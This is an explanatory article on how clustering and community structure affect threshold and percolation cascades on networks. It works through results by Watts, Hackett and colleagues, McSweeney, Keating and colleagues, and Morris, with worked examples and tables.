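# How clustering and community structure affect cascades on networks

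## What are cascades, clustering and modularity?

A cascade on a network is a change of state that starts at a few nodes and spreads to others along the links between them. The nodes may be people taking up a fad, banks defaulting on their debts, or parts of a power grid, such as the one that failed across the western United States on 10 August 1996. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) posed the puzzle behind most later work, which is why a system that regularly absorbs small shocks can be overwhelmed by one that looked no different from the rest. He explained this by the pattern of links. Real networks have two features that his random networks lacked. People's friends tend to know one another, which creates many triangles in the network, and people form groups that have few links to the outside. Whether either feature helps or hinders a cascade depends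 on how a node responds to its neighbours.

### The threshold rule

A node's neighbours are the nodes it shares a link with. Its degree, k, is the number of neighbours it has, and z is the average degree over the network. A few nodes, the seeds, start active, and ρ0 is their share of all nodes. Under Watts's rule, an inactive node becomes active once at least a fraction θ of its neighbours are active, and then stays active.

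A node with five neighbours and θ = 0.3 needs two active neighbours to activate, because one is only a fraction of 0.2 and two are 0.4. In general, a node with k neighbours needs θk active ones, rounded up. With the same θ, a node with three neighbours needs one and a node with ten needs three, so well-connected nodes are harder to activate. Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single active neighbour can activate it, which requires k ≤ 1/θ.

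One source of the rule is a game in which each node chooses between an old and a new technology. Two neighbours each gain q if both use the new technology, 1 − q if both keep the old one, and nothing if they differ. Porter and Gleeson (2014) show in *Dynamical Systems on Networks* that a node with m of its k neighbours on the new technology gains mq by switching and (k − m)(1 − q) by staying, so switching becomes worthwhile once m/k reaches 1 − q. The threshold of 0.3 thus corresponds to q = 0.7.

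Some models use the number of active neighbours instead of the fraction. McSweeney (2015), in *Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks*, defends the fraction by arguing that a person should be more swayed to adopt a new technology when four of five friends have it than when six of fifty do. Porter and Gleeson suspect that the number may matter more for Facebook posts. The two rules are equivalent if every node has the same degree. Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion*, state the rule as "more than θ" but calculate with "at least θ", which changes the result when the fraction exactly equals θ. With θ = 0.4 and twenty neighbours, a node needs nine active neighbours under the stated rule but eight under the one used in the calculations.

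### Simple and complex contagion

*Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) uses a response function F(m,k) to describe a whole family of spreading processes. F(m,k) is the probability that a node with k neighbours activates when m of them are active, and F1 and F2 are its values at m = 1 and m = 2.

Percolation, the study of how a network holds together as its parts fail, belongs to this family. In bond percolation each link works with probability p, and a node joins the cascade if at least one working link ties it to an active neighbour. All m links fail with probability (1 − p)^m, so F = 1 − (1 − p)^m. In site percolation the nodes themselves work with probability p. A working node joins on its first contact and a broken one never joins, so F = p for every m from 1 upwards. In the threshold model F jumps from 0 to 1 when m/k reaches θ, and if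 thresholds vary, F is the share of nodes whose threshold is m/k or lower. For a node with five neighbours, with p and θ both at 0.3, the values are:

| Process | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site percolation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bond percolation | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Threshold model | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Bond percolation is a simple contagion because each active neighbour gives an independent chance of activation, and the second contact adds less (0.21) than the first. The usual models of infectious disease work this way. The threshold node shows complex contagion, in which several active neighbours are needed or have a much larger effect together than one does alone. *Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion* (Dodds and Watts, 2004) presents a model with memory of past exposures that covers both kinds and the cases between them. A threshold model is not complex for every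 node, since a node with three neighbours and θ = 0.3 activates on one contact.

A long-range link speeds up a simple contagion by carrying it to a distant region. But the link delivers a single exposure, as *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) points out, and a node that needs two exposures stays inactive.

### When one seed is enough

A cascade is global when it reaches a non-vanishing share of a very large network. To find out when one seed can start a global cascade, we can build a network by giving every node z loose ends and joining the ends in random pairs. This network is locally tree-like, meaning that a typical node has no closed loops within a distance that increases as the network grows, so its neighbours influence it independently. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Tree-Based Theory for Networks with Clustering*, Melnik, Hackett and colleagues (2010) found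 that calculations assuming a tree-like structure can stay accurate even on networks full of triangles, such as Facebook friendships at 100 universities, provided that typical distances between nodes are close to those in a randomly rewired copy.

The condition then follows from counting. A node that has just become active caught the change through one of its z links, which leaves z − 1 links to inactive nodes. Each of those nodes has exactly one active neighbour, because no loop exists through which a second could reach it, and so it activates with probability F1. Each activation therefore causes (z − 1)F1 further activations on average. If that number is below 1 the cascade shrinks from round to round and dies. It can grow without limit only if

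F1 > 1/(z − 1).

With z = 5, a cascade can spread from a single seed only if F1 is greater than one quarter, meaning that more than a quarter of the nodes have a θ of 0.2 or less. If all nodes have θ = 0.3, then F1 = 0 and a single seed activates no other nodes.

Watts derived the general condition for networks with unequal degrees: the average of k(k − 1)F(1,k) over all nodes must exceed z. Because k(k − 1) rises with degree while F(1,k) falls, a suitable threshold gives a range of mean degrees in which one seed can start a cascade. Below this range the network is too sparse for a cascade to spread, and above it most nodes have too many neighbours for a single active one to activate them. The condition does not include F2, which matters only when triangles let a second neighbour become active early.

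### Triangles

The clustering coefficient, C, measures how often two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other. A connected triple is a node and two of its neighbours, and C is the fraction of triples whose three nodes form a triangle. Each triangle contains three triples, so C equals three times the number of triangles divided by the number of triples. For example, if a fourth node is attached to one corner of a triangle, that corner is the centre of three triples and the other two corners are the centres of one each. This gives five triples and one triangle, so C = 3/5.

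Melnik and colleagues average a local version of C over all nodes and report values between 0.19 and 0.41 for their Facebook networks. In a network built by joining loose ends at random, C is close to zero and typically falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of nodes N grows.

### Communities and modularity

A community, or module, is a group of nodes with more links among themselves than to the rest of the network. A link between two communities is a bridge. The mixing parameter μ is the share of all links that are bridges, so a small μ means strong communities.

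Modularity, Q, compares the links inside communities with the number that chance would produce. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) gives the definition that Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan proposed in 2004:

Q = Σ (e_ii − a_i²).

The sum runs over the communities, e_ii is the share of links inside community i, and a_i is the share of all link ends attached to nodes in that community. If link ends were paired at random, both ends of a link would fall in community i with probability a_i².

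For two communities of equal size and equal mean degree the sum is short. A share 1 − μ of the links lies inside communities, half of it in each, so e_ii = (1 − μ)/2. Each community owns half of all link ends, so a_i = 1/2. Hence

Q = 2 × [(1 − μ)/2 − 1/4] = 1/2 − μ.

Q is 1/2 when there are no bridges and zero when half of all links are bridges, as expected if links formed without regard to community. The maximum is 1/2 because there are only two communities. For n equal communities, the same steps give Q = 1 − 1/n − μ.

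Q is calculated for a particular division of the network. Software that searches for the division with the highest Q can find a high value even in a random network, because of chance fluctuations. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) therefore advises comparing the highest Q found with the highest Q for a random graph of the same size, and questions the common rule that a value of 0.3 to 0.4 indicates real communities.

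### Why triangles and communities are different things

Writers on cascades often use "clustering" to mean modularity as well, although a network can have either without the other. For example, in a figure caption, Nematzadeh and colleagues describe networks with stronger and weaker communities as having different "degrees of clustering".

If two random networks of 50,000 nodes each have a mean degree of 10, and one link in a hundred is a bridge between them, then μ = 0.01 and Q = 0.49, close to the maximum. But C is only about 0.0002, because the chance that a link joins two neighbours of a node is about 10/50,000. The main simulations of Nematzadeh and colleagues use similar networks, with 131,056 nodes and a mean degree of 20, so C cannot be much above 0.0003 at any μ up to 1/2. Triangles are therefore not the cause of any effect that communities have on cascades in those simulations.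 Small, dense networks can have much higher clustering. With 1,024 nodes and a mean degree of 200, Nematzadeh and colleagues measured C = 0.38 at μ = 0.01.

In the opposite case, every node is a corner of two triangles and has no other links, and the three nodes in each triangle are chosen at random. Each node has degree 4 and is the centre of six triples, two of them closed, so C = 1/3. The network has no planted communities. If the nodes are divided into two halves at random, about half of the links run between the halves, so Q is near zero for this split. Hackett and colleagues study networks of this family, which can also include links that are not part of any triangle.

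### Four outcomes

"Larger" or "easier" cascades can mean at least four things: a higher probability that one seed starts a global cascade, a larger expected final size, a smaller fraction of nodes needed as seeds, or faster spread.

The probability of a global cascade can be calculated separately from its size. Suppose every node in a very large random network has three neighbours, and 60 per cent of nodes respond to a single active neighbour. After the seed, each active node has two other neighbours and activates 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 of them on average. Because this is more than one, global cascades are possible. Let x be the probability that a given link out of an active node does not lead to a global cascade. Either the node at the far end does not respond, or it responds but neither of its two onward links leads to a global cascade, so x = 0.4 + 0.6x², which gives x = 2/3. The seed has three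 links, so it fails to start a global cascade with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27 and starts one about 70 per cent of the time.

The final size depends on the other 40 per cent of nodes, which that calculation did not include. A global cascade stops at about 42 per cent of the network if these nodes never activate, but reaches the whole network if two active neighbours are enough to activate them. The probability that one seed starts a global cascade is 70 per cent in both cases, because no node has two active neighbours in the early stages.

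Experiments with many seeds hide how rarely a single seed would succeed. McSweeney points to simulations that start with 100 seeds in a network of 100,000 nodes. These seeds are only 0.1 per cent of the nodes, but if a single seed succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the probability that at least one of 100 scattered seeds succeeds is 99.4 per cent. Such runs therefore measure the size of cascades, not the chance that one seed starts one.

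Enough seeds together may start a cascade that no single seed could. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports simulations on 4,500 nodes with a mean degree of 11.5, in which only nodes with up to four neighbours were vulnerable. It took about 215 seeds, or 4.8 per cent of nodes, for the cascade to reach the whole network in roughly one run in five. The change from too few seeds to enough was abrupt, typically spanning no more than a tenth of that number. Nematzadeh and colleagues use the smallest sufficient seed fraction as their measure when they argue that intermediate modularity is optimal, and they place all seeds in one community. For people who want to prevent cascades, *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* asks the stricter question of which structures stop every possible set of seeds up to a given size, including the worst-placed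 one.

Speed is most useful for comparing networks when cascades reach the same size on all of them. *Networks of agglomeration* (2026) simulated contagion on social networks formed at different population densities, with 50 networks per density and 50 runs of each type of contagion on each network. Simple contagions started from one person and reached everybody in every run, so only their time course could be compared. Complex contagions started from 5 per cent of the population, so the two sets of runs cannot be used to answer the same question about seeds.

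A change in network structure can move these measures in opposite directions, so how safe a network seems can depend on the measure used. As Watts raised the mean degree towards the upper limit of the range in which one seed can trigger a global cascade, these cascades became larger but rarer. Just inside that limit, only one occurred in 1,000 trials. The time a cascade took to finish also rose steeply near the limit.

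## Do triangles help a cascade or hinder it?

A triangle can both hinder and help a cascade. Suppose node A has just become active and has two inactive neighbours, B and C. If B and C are linked to each other, each has one fewer link to a node further out than it would without the triangle, so the cascade has fewer ways to spread. But the link also lets B and C influence each other. If B activates, C has two active neighbours, and may respond to both even if it did not respond to A alone. Which effect is larger depends on how much a second active neighbour raises a node's chance of activating.

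### Networks made of links and triangles

The condition for a single seed, F1 > 1/(z − 1), applies to networks without short loops. In 2009 Mark Newman and Joel Miller independently proposed a way to add triangles while keeping the calculation manageable. Each node receives s ends of single links and t corners of triangles, so its degree is s + 2t. The link ends are then joined at random in pairs, and the corners in threes. In a very large network, two triangles almost never share a link, and other short loops are rare. The triangles therefore form a tree-like pattern, and a node's triangles influence it independently.

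This construction limits how much clustering a network can have. A node of degree k has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of neighbours, and since its triangles share no links, at most k/2 of those pairs can be linked. If all nodes have degree k, C therefore cannot exceed 1/(k − 1), which is 0.2 for k = 6 and about 0.05 for k = 20. The second figure is well below the values that Melnik and colleagues measured on Facebook. Results for networks built this way describe the effect of separate triangles, not of the overlapping groups found in real friendships.

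### Counting the onward links

Hackett and colleagues compare the two effects in a network where every node has z neighbours. They start from an active node A with two inactive neighbours, B and C, and count the links from an activated B or C to nodes further out.

Without the triangle, B and C each activate with probability F1, and each has z − 1 links besides the one to A, so the expected number of onward links is 2F1(z − 1).

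With the triangle, B and C have only z − 2 onward links each, because one of their links joins them to each other. Three outcomes produce onward links:

| What B and C do | Probability | Onward links |
|---|---|---|
| Both respond to A alone | F1² | 2(z − 2) |
| One responds to A alone, and the other responds once it has two active neighbours | 2F1(F2 − F1) | 2(z − 2) |
| One responds to A alone, and the other does not respond even to two | 2F1(1 − F2) | z − 2 |

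The second row contains F2 − F1 because this is the probability that a node ignores one active neighbour but responds to two. Multiplying each probability by its number of links and adding the rows gives

2F1(z − 2)(F2 − F1 + 1).

This is larger than 2F1(z − 1) if

F2 − F1 > 1/(z − 2).

Each neighbour that responds to A has one fewer onward link because of the triangle, but it activates its partner with probability F2 − F1, and the partner has z − 2 onward links. The triangle helps the cascade if the expected gain, (F2 − F1)(z − 2), is greater than the one link lost.

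To find out whether triangles make global cascades possible or prevent them, Hackett and colleagues apply this inequality at the border where a network without triangles only just allows a cascade, F1 = 1/(z − 1). Triangles then help if

F2 > 1/(z − 1) + 1/(z − 2) = (2z − 3)/((z − 2)(z − 1)).

For example, when z = 5, the border is at F1 = 0.25. B and C then have an average of 2 onward links without the triangle and 1.5 × (F2 + 0.75) with it, so the triangle increases the number of onward links if F2 is above 0.583.

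Hackett and colleagues derive the same criterion from their full equations for the cascade. They give one triangle to a fraction of the nodes and check whether this moves the network above or below the border.

Both counts contain the factor F1, so a triangle helps only after one of its members has responded to a single active neighbour. If every node needs two active neighbours, separate triangles do not help a cascade spread from a single seed.

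### Why a simple contagion never benefits

At the border, the first active neighbour contributes F1 = 1/(z − 1). The criterion requires the second to add more than 1/(z − 2), which is larger, so triangles can help only if the second active neighbour adds more than the first.

Neither form of percolation meets this requirement. In site percolation, F1 and F2 both equal p, so the second neighbour adds nothing. In bond percolation, F1 = p and F2 = 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², so the second neighbour adds p − p². At the border, where p = 1/(z − 1), this equals (z − 2)/(z − 1)². It would exceed the required 1/(z − 2) only if (z − 2)² were greater than (z − 1)², which is impossible for z above 2. Triangles therefore raise the value of p needed for a global cascade in both processes.

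The proof applies only at the boundary where global cascades become possible. In bond percolation with z = 10 and p = 0.5, a second active neighbour raises a node's chance of activation by 0.25. This is more than 1/(z − 2) = 0.125, so a triangle produces more onward links. But a network without triangles needs only p = 1/9 for a global cascade, so at p = 0.5 one is possible without the extra links.

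### Thresholds that vary from node to node

In the threshold model, the second neighbour can add much more than the first. Hackett and colleagues draw the thresholds from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and for each z they choose the mean that puts the network without triangles exactly at the border.

With z = 5, a quarter of the nodes must respond to one active neighbour, so a quarter of the thresholds must be 0.2 or lower. In a normal distribution a quarter of the values lie at least 0.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the mean threshold is about 0.267. Two active neighbours make up a fraction of 0.4, which is 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, and about 91 per cent of nodes have a threshold at or below that. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

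| z | F1 at the border | F2 needed | F2 obtained | Effect of triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 1.000 | Hinder |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.583 | 0.907 | Help |
| 30 | 0.0345 | 0.0702 | 0.0687 | Hinder |

When each node has three neighbours, triangles cannot help any cascade, whatever its thresholds, because F2 would have to reach 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. A node in a triangle has only one onward link instead of two, and even if its partner in the triangle always responds, that does not make up for the lost link.

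At z = 30 the criterion narrowly fails for a different reason. One more active neighbour raises the active fraction by only 1/30, a third of a standard deviation. The second neighbour therefore adds 0.034, about as much as the first, but the criterion requires 0.036.

Hackett and colleagues report that triangles hinder cascades when z is at most 3 or at least 29, and help them in between. They confirmed the switch near z = 3 by simulating networks of 100,000 nodes. With z = 3, more triangles made the expected cascade smaller at every mean threshold, and with z = 5 they made it larger.

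The upper limit of 29 is less certain than the lower one because it depends on how widely the thresholds vary. With a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.1, F2 at z = 30 would be about 0.12, well above the 0.07 needed. Hackett and colleagues found a similar pattern for other standard deviations, but the limit changes. The derivation also assumes that no node activates without an active neighbour, but a normal distribution gives some nodes a threshold below zero, so they are active from the start. These make up 0.4 per cent of nodes at z = 5 and 1.6 per cent at z = 30, where they are nearly half of the 3.4 per cent that the calculation counts as responding to one active neighbour and passing the cascade on.

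### The probability that one seed succeeds

The criterion shows which way triangles move the border, but not how likely a single seed is to start a global cascade. McSweeney calculated that probability for networks made entirely of triangles, where the number of triangles per node has a Poisson distribution and every degree is even. He compared each network with one that has the same degrees but randomly paired links. Clustering lowered the probability of a global cascade at low thresholds and raised it at higher ones.

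At very low thresholds every node responds to one active neighbour, so a seed fails to start a cascade only if it lies outside the giant component, the connected part that contains a non-vanishing share of the network. If nodes belong to one triangle on average, 37 per cent have no links. In the network without triangles, nearly all the others are in the giant component, so a random seed starts a cascade 63 per cent of the time.

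In the triangle network some nodes belong to small, separate groups, where a cascade cannot become global. Let u be the probability that a node reached through one triangle does not lead to a global cascade through its other triangles. The node has one other triangle on average, and a triangle fails to lead to a global cascade only if both of its other corners fail. If the number of triangles per node follows a Poisson distribution, then u = exp(u² − 1), which gives u ≈ 0.45. A random seed also has one triangle on average, so it fails with the same probability and starts a global cascade only 55 per cent of the time.

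Triangles have the opposite effect in McSweeney's example where nodes belong to three triangles on average, giving a mean degree of 6. With θ = 0.19, nodes of degree 2 and 4 respond to one active neighbour, and nodes of degree 6, 8 and 10 need two. Without triangles, a global cascade requires the average of k(k − 1)F1 to exceed the mean degree, by Watts's condition. The average here is 3, so a global cascade is impossible in that case.

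To see what changes in the triangle network, consider a triangle with one active corner and count the further triangles that each of the other two corners brings into the cascade:

- A corner that responds to one active neighbour does so directly. Averaged over all nodes that could be at the corner, this contributes 0.149 further triangles.
- A corner that needs two active neighbours activates only if the remaining corner responds to one, which has a probability of 0.199. Such corners have many other triangles, and would contribute 1.79 on average if they always activated. Their actual contribution is 0.199 × 1.79 = 0.357.

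The two corners together bring in 2 × (0.149 + 0.357) = 1.01 further triangles. This is just above one, so global cascades are possible but rare. More than two-thirds of these triangles come from nodes that a single active neighbour could not activate.

With θ = 0.21, nodes of degree 10 need three active neighbours instead of two. The 1.79 falls to 1.12 and the total to 0.74, so global cascades are impossible. (McSweeney prints 0.983 for this total, but his formula gives 0.74. The conclusion is the same.) Without triangles, a global cascade would need a threshold of 1/6 or less, at which nodes of degree 6 activate when one neighbour is active. In this example, triangles raise the highest threshold that allows global cascades from 1/6 to 1/5.

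McSweeney checked the probabilities by simulating 200 cascades per setting on networks of 10,000 nodes. As he expected, the agreement was not always close, because finite networks contain additional loops that can give a node a second active neighbour early on. Simulations therefore tend to overestimate the probability for an infinite network.

### The range of mean degrees shifts upwards

For a fixed threshold, global cascades occur only within a range of mean degrees. In *Clustering determines the dynamics of complex contagions in multiplex networks*, Zhuang, Arenas and Yağan (2016) showed that triangles move both ends of this range upwards in networks with two kinds of link, such as face-to-face and online contacts. In their comparison, the threshold was 0.18, everyone had links of the first kind, and half of the people also had links of the second kind, which carried a quarter of the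 weight. They varied the number of triangles among links of the first kind while keeping the mean and variance of the degrees fixed.

At the lower end of the range of mean degrees that allow cascades, triangles use up links that would otherwise join separate parts of the network, so a clustered network needs a higher mean degree before cascades can spread. At the upper end, most nodes need a second active neighbour before they activate, and triangles provide it, so cascades remain possible at mean degrees where they would otherwise stop.

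Zhuang and colleagues found this shift in both the probability and the expected size of a global cascade. Clustering switched from reducing the expected size to increasing it at a mean degree of about 3.6, counting both kinds of link.

A different kind of clustering can make cascades easier to start but smaller. In *How Clustering Affects Epidemics in Random Networks*, Coupechoux and Lelarge (2012) begin with a random network and replace some nodes with cliques, groups in which every member is linked to every other. A node with five neighbours becomes a clique of five, and each member takes over one of the original links. Each member then has four neighbours inside the clique and one outside, so six of its ten pairs of neighbours are linked. A network made only of such cliques has C = 0.6, whereas separate triangles cannot take C above 0.25 when every node has five neighbours.

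Coupechoux and Lelarge also find that clustering hinders the spread of simple contagion. In their threshold model, it hinders cascades when the mean degree is low. When the mean degree is high, clustering makes global cascades possible at thresholds that would otherwise prevent them, but the cascades reach fewer nodes. Zhuang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the cascades also became larger. The shape of the clusters probably explains the difference, because a clique whose members have one outside link each can keep a cascade out.

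### When each exposure adds a little more

In a threshold model, a node never activates below its threshold and always activates once the threshold is reached. Keating, Gleeson and O'Sullivan (2021), in *A multi-type branching process method for modelling complex contagion on clustered networks*, study a more gradual form of reinforcement, based on an online experiment with people. An active node gets one chance to activate each inactive neighbour and then plays no further part. A node activates on its first exposure with probability p1. If it does not, it activates on the second with probability p2 = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − α), and the probability rises again with each later exposure. The parameter α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the strength of reinforcement. When α = 0, every exposure has the same probability of activating the node, so the contagion is simple.

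Keating and colleagues use a multi-type branching process, which tracks cliques rather than the new active nodes that each active node produces, as an ordinary branching process does. They sort triangles and larger cliques into types by how many of their members are active, inactive or finished, then calculate how many cliques of each type a clique of any given type produces on average. Global cascades are possible if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these averages, which is the long-run growth factor per step, is more than one.

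They apply this to networks in which every node has six neighbours. If each node belongs to three triangles, the condition can be worked out by hand. An active corner activates 2p1 of the other two corners directly, on average. Each of these then activates its partner with probability (1 − p1)p2, and every new active node belongs to two further triangles. The border is therefore at

4p1[1 + (1 − p1)p2] = 1.

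A network of single links has its border at p1 = 1/5. At that value, the triangle network is above its own border if p2 is more than 0.3125, which means an α of more than 0.14. The criterion of Hackett and colleagues gives the same result. It requires the amount added by the second exposure, F2 − F1 = (1 − p1)p2, to exceed 1/(z − 2) = 0.25, so p2 must exceed 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125. The criterion thus also holds when nodes stop influencing others after one step.

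Keating and colleagues also include cliques of four. Their equations give these values of p1 above which global cascades are possible:

| Each node belongs to | C | No reinforcement (α = 0) | Strong reinforcement (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six single links | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Three triangles | 0.2 | 0.214 | 0.168 |
| Two cliques of four | 0.4 | 0.238 | 0.150 |

Without reinforcement, the least clustered network favors cascades most and the most clustered favors them least. Strong reinforcement reverses this order. Reinforcement makes no difference on the network of single links, because no node there has a second exposure early in a cascade. In a small range of p1 just below 0.2, with moderate α, only the triangle network allows global cascades, so an intermediate amount of clustering can be best for spreading.

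Keating, Gleeson and O'Sullivan (2022), in *A generating-function approach to modelling complex contagion on clustered networks*, extend the method to nodes with different numbers of links and triangles, and calculate the distribution of cascade sizes instead of the average. On an artificial network of 5,000 nodes with a mean degree of 9, a calculation that ignored triangles was accurate for simple contagion. For complex contagion, it predicted smaller cascades than the simulations produced, while a calculation that included triangles matched the simulations closely.

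Keating and colleagues then tested the method on a power grid, a network of scientific co-authors and the metabolic network of a worm, after dividing each into single links and triangles that share no links. Including triangles in the calculation improved the predictions of cascade sizes, although the gain was very small for the power grid. For the network of 379 co-authors, the method was accurate for cascades of up to three nodes, which were 99.2 per cent of the total, but it predicted too few large ones. Keating and colleagues attribute this error to larger cliques, which they had to break up into triangles and single links. The network's small size does not explain the error, since the method worked well on artificial networks of about the same size. All these tests used settings in which cascades die out, so they do not show how well the method would predict global cascades on real networks.

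### Triangles do not by themselves make cascades abrupt

In complex contagions, a small increase in the chance of activation often takes the cascade's final size from almost nothing to a large share of the network. Researchers have often attributed such jumps to groups, in which several members influence the same person. Keating and Hébert-Dufresne (2025) tested this in *Loops, not groups* by separating two ways in which the third member of a triangle can receive a second exposure. In one, the first active member activates the second, which then exposes the third. In the other, the cascade enters the triangle from outside along two separate paths, completing a long loop through the network.

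Each kind of second exposure had its own strength. A reinforced exposure counted as much as ten ordinary ones, so if an ordinary exposure works with probability 0.1, a reinforced one works with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. The networks had a mean degree of 6.5 and an average of one, two or three triangles per node.

Reinforcement within triangles made global cascades more likely and larger, but their size rose smoothly from zero as the chance of transmission increased. Reinforcement between separate paths made the size jump, even without reinforcement within triangles. The probability that one seed starts a global cascade rose smoothly in all cases. Keating and Hébert-Dufresne's equation for this probability contains no term for separate paths, because two branches of a cascade rarely meet again until the cascade is already large.

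Triangles matter most at the start of a cascade, when a node's second active neighbour can come only from the same triangle as its first. Once the cascade has reached a large part of the network, long loops provide second exposures throughout it, even if the network has no triangles.

### When adding triangles also changes who is linked to whom

Hackett and colleagues derived their criterion for networks in which all nodes have the same degree, because when degrees vary, adding triangles can also change the correlation between the degrees of linked nodes. A difference in cascades between a clustered and an unclustered network may then be due to that change rather than to the triangles.

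For example, suppose half of the nodes have degree 3, the other half have degree 4, and all have a threshold of 0.3. Nodes of degree 3 activate when one neighbour is active, and nodes of degree 4 activate when two are. If links form at random, a link leads to a node of degree 3 with probability 3/7. A newly active node of degree 3 has two onward links, so it activates 2 × 3/7 ≈ 0.86 others on average. Because this is below one, a single seed cannot start a global cascade.

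When as many links as possible are in triangles, each node of degree 4 is a corner of two triangles, and each node of degree 3 is a corner of one and has one link outside any triangle. Only nodes of degree 3 have links outside triangles, so these links always join two nodes of degree 3. A link in a triangle leads to a node of degree 3 with probability 1/3, because nodes of degree 4 are corners of twice as many triangles. A link from a node of degree 3 therefore leads to another node of degree 3 with probability (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, up from 3/7.

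Global cascades are possible in this triangle network, but the triangles may not be the cause. In a network with no triangles and the same probability of 5/9, a newly active node of degree 3 would activate 2 × 5/9 = 1.11 others on average. The easily activated nodes are now linked to each other often enough to sustain a cascade without triangles.

Hackett and colleagues encountered this problem when they simulated site percolation on networks with unequal degrees. Triangles appeared to hinder the spread, as the criterion predicts, but they did not take this as evidence of the effect of triangles alone.

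The problem affects some of the comparisons above more than others. It does not arise in McSweeney's networks, where all links belong to triangles whose corners are matched at random, so a node's degree has no influence on its neighbours' degrees. Zhuang and colleagues chose their distributions so that a single link and a triangle lead to nodes with the same spread of degrees. Adding triangles therefore does not change the pattern of degrees. In Coupechoux and Lelarge's networks, all members of a clique have the same degree. When degrees vary, adding cliques therefore also adds links between nodes of equal degree, which could partly explain the smaller cascades they found.

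## When does a close-knit group stop a cascade?

A group with enough links among its own members can stay inactive while every node around it is active. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, found the exact condition for this. He calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the group. In terms of the threshold θ, his result has two halves:

- If a group contains no seeds and every member has more than a share 1 − θ of its neighbours inside, no cascade can enter it.
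- If a cascade stops before it reaches the whole network, the nodes that are still inactive form such a group.

Morris worked with infinite networks and finite sets of seeds, but the argument also holds for any given set of seeds in a finite network.

For the first half, suppose a cascade enters the group, and consider the first member to activate. No other member is active yet, so all of its active neighbours are outside the group. But the fraction of its neighbours inside the group is more than 1 − θ, so the fraction outside is less than θ, which is too small to activate it. Therefore no member can be the first to activate, and the whole group stays inactive.

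For the second half, consider any node that is still inactive after the cascade has stopped. Less than a share θ of its neighbours are active, since otherwise it would activate too. So more than a share 1 − θ of its neighbours are also in the set of inactive nodes. This is true of every node in that set, so the set meets the condition.

A node with 20 neighbours and θ = 0.4 activates once eight of them are active. Each member of a protected group can therefore have at most seven neighbours outside the group, so it needs at least 13 inside.

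Under the second half, the group that stops a cascade need not be a community. If three seeds in a large random network activate nobody, that group is every other node in the network.

### Why an average does not protect a group

Morris defines a group's cohesion as the smallest fraction of neighbours that any member has inside the group. He illustrates this with people on a line who each have two neighbours. In a long stretch of the line, everyone has both neighbours inside the stretch except the two people at its ends, who have only one. The cohesion of the stretch is therefore 1/2, however long it is. If θ is 1/2 or less, an active neighbour outside the stretch activates the person at the end, who activates the next, and so on through the stretch.

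The same problem arises in random networks with communities. Suppose every node has 20 neighbours, θ = 0.4, and each link leaves the community with probability μ = 0.22. The average member has 4.4 neighbours outside, well below the eight that would activate it. But the number follows a binomial distribution, and 5.4 per cent of members have eight or more. If all nodes outside are active, these members activate first, which can bring others who already had six or seven active neighbours up to eight. In a very large community, the active share rises from 5 per cent to about 10, 17 and 32 per cent in the next three rounds, and eventually the whole community activates.

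How evenly the outside links are shared out can matter more than how many there are:

| Links to the outside | μ | Members with eight or more | Final active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly seven per member | 0.35 | None | 0 |
| Placed at random | 0.15 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Placed at random | 0.22 | 5.4% | 100% |

The first community has the most links to the outside and is the only one that stays completely inactive. In the second, a few members activate, but not enough to bring in many others. The second community as a whole fails Morris's condition, but a smaller group containing more than 99 per cent of its members meets it.

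A community can thus be safe in two senses. Worst-node protection means no member can activate, and verifying it requires checking every member. Average protection means there are too few weak members to start a cascade inside the community, and it can fail abruptly as μ rises. Worst-node protection is hard to get in a random community of 50,000, because about one member will have eight outside neighbours even at μ = 0.065.

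### Closed groups and overlapping groups

A network with a high clustering coefficient may not contain groups close-knit enough to stop a cascade. Morris compares networks by their contagion threshold, the highest θ at which some finite set of seeds can activate an infinite network. Two of his examples have almost the same clustering but very different contagion thresholds.

Two networks with similar clustering can have very different contagion thresholds. In the first, people stand on a line and each is linked to the five nearest people on either side. In the second, people are grouped into regions of nine who are all linked to each other, and each person also has one link to each of the two adjacent regions. Everyone has ten neighbours in both networks, and the clustering coefficient C is 0.67 on the line and 0.62 in the regions. But the contagion threshold is 0.5 on the line and only 0.1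 in the regions, because a person next to five active people on the line has five active neighbours out of ten, whereas a person next to a fully active region has only one.

On the line, neighbourhoods overlap, so each newly active person adds to the pressure on the next few people. Triangles are just as common in the regions, but members of a region share few contacts with outsiders.

No network has a contagion threshold above 1/2. Morris proves this by counting the links between active and inactive nodes. If θ is above 1/2, each node that activates has more active than inactive neighbours, so its activation reduces the number of these links. If every node has 20 neighbours and θ = 0.6, each activation reduces the number by at least four. A hundred seeds have at most 2,000 links to inactive nodes, so they can activate at most 500 others, whether or not the network has communities.

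### Cliques as barriers

The simplest barriers of this kind are the cliques that replace some of the nodes in Coupechoux and Lelarge's networks. In a clique of k nodes, each member has k − 1 neighbours inside and one outside. If one active neighbour is enough to activate a member, the cascade enters and activates the whole clique. Otherwise, the clique stays inactive even when all k of its outside neighbours are active. With θ = 0.15, cliques of up to six nodes let the cascade through and larger ones stop it.

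This explains why cliques make cascades smaller. A single node with ten neighbours can activate late in a cascade, once two of them are active, but a clique of ten never does, because no member has more than one neighbour outside it. If cliques replace all nodes, a cascade from one seed reaches only nodes that need only one active neighbour to activate.

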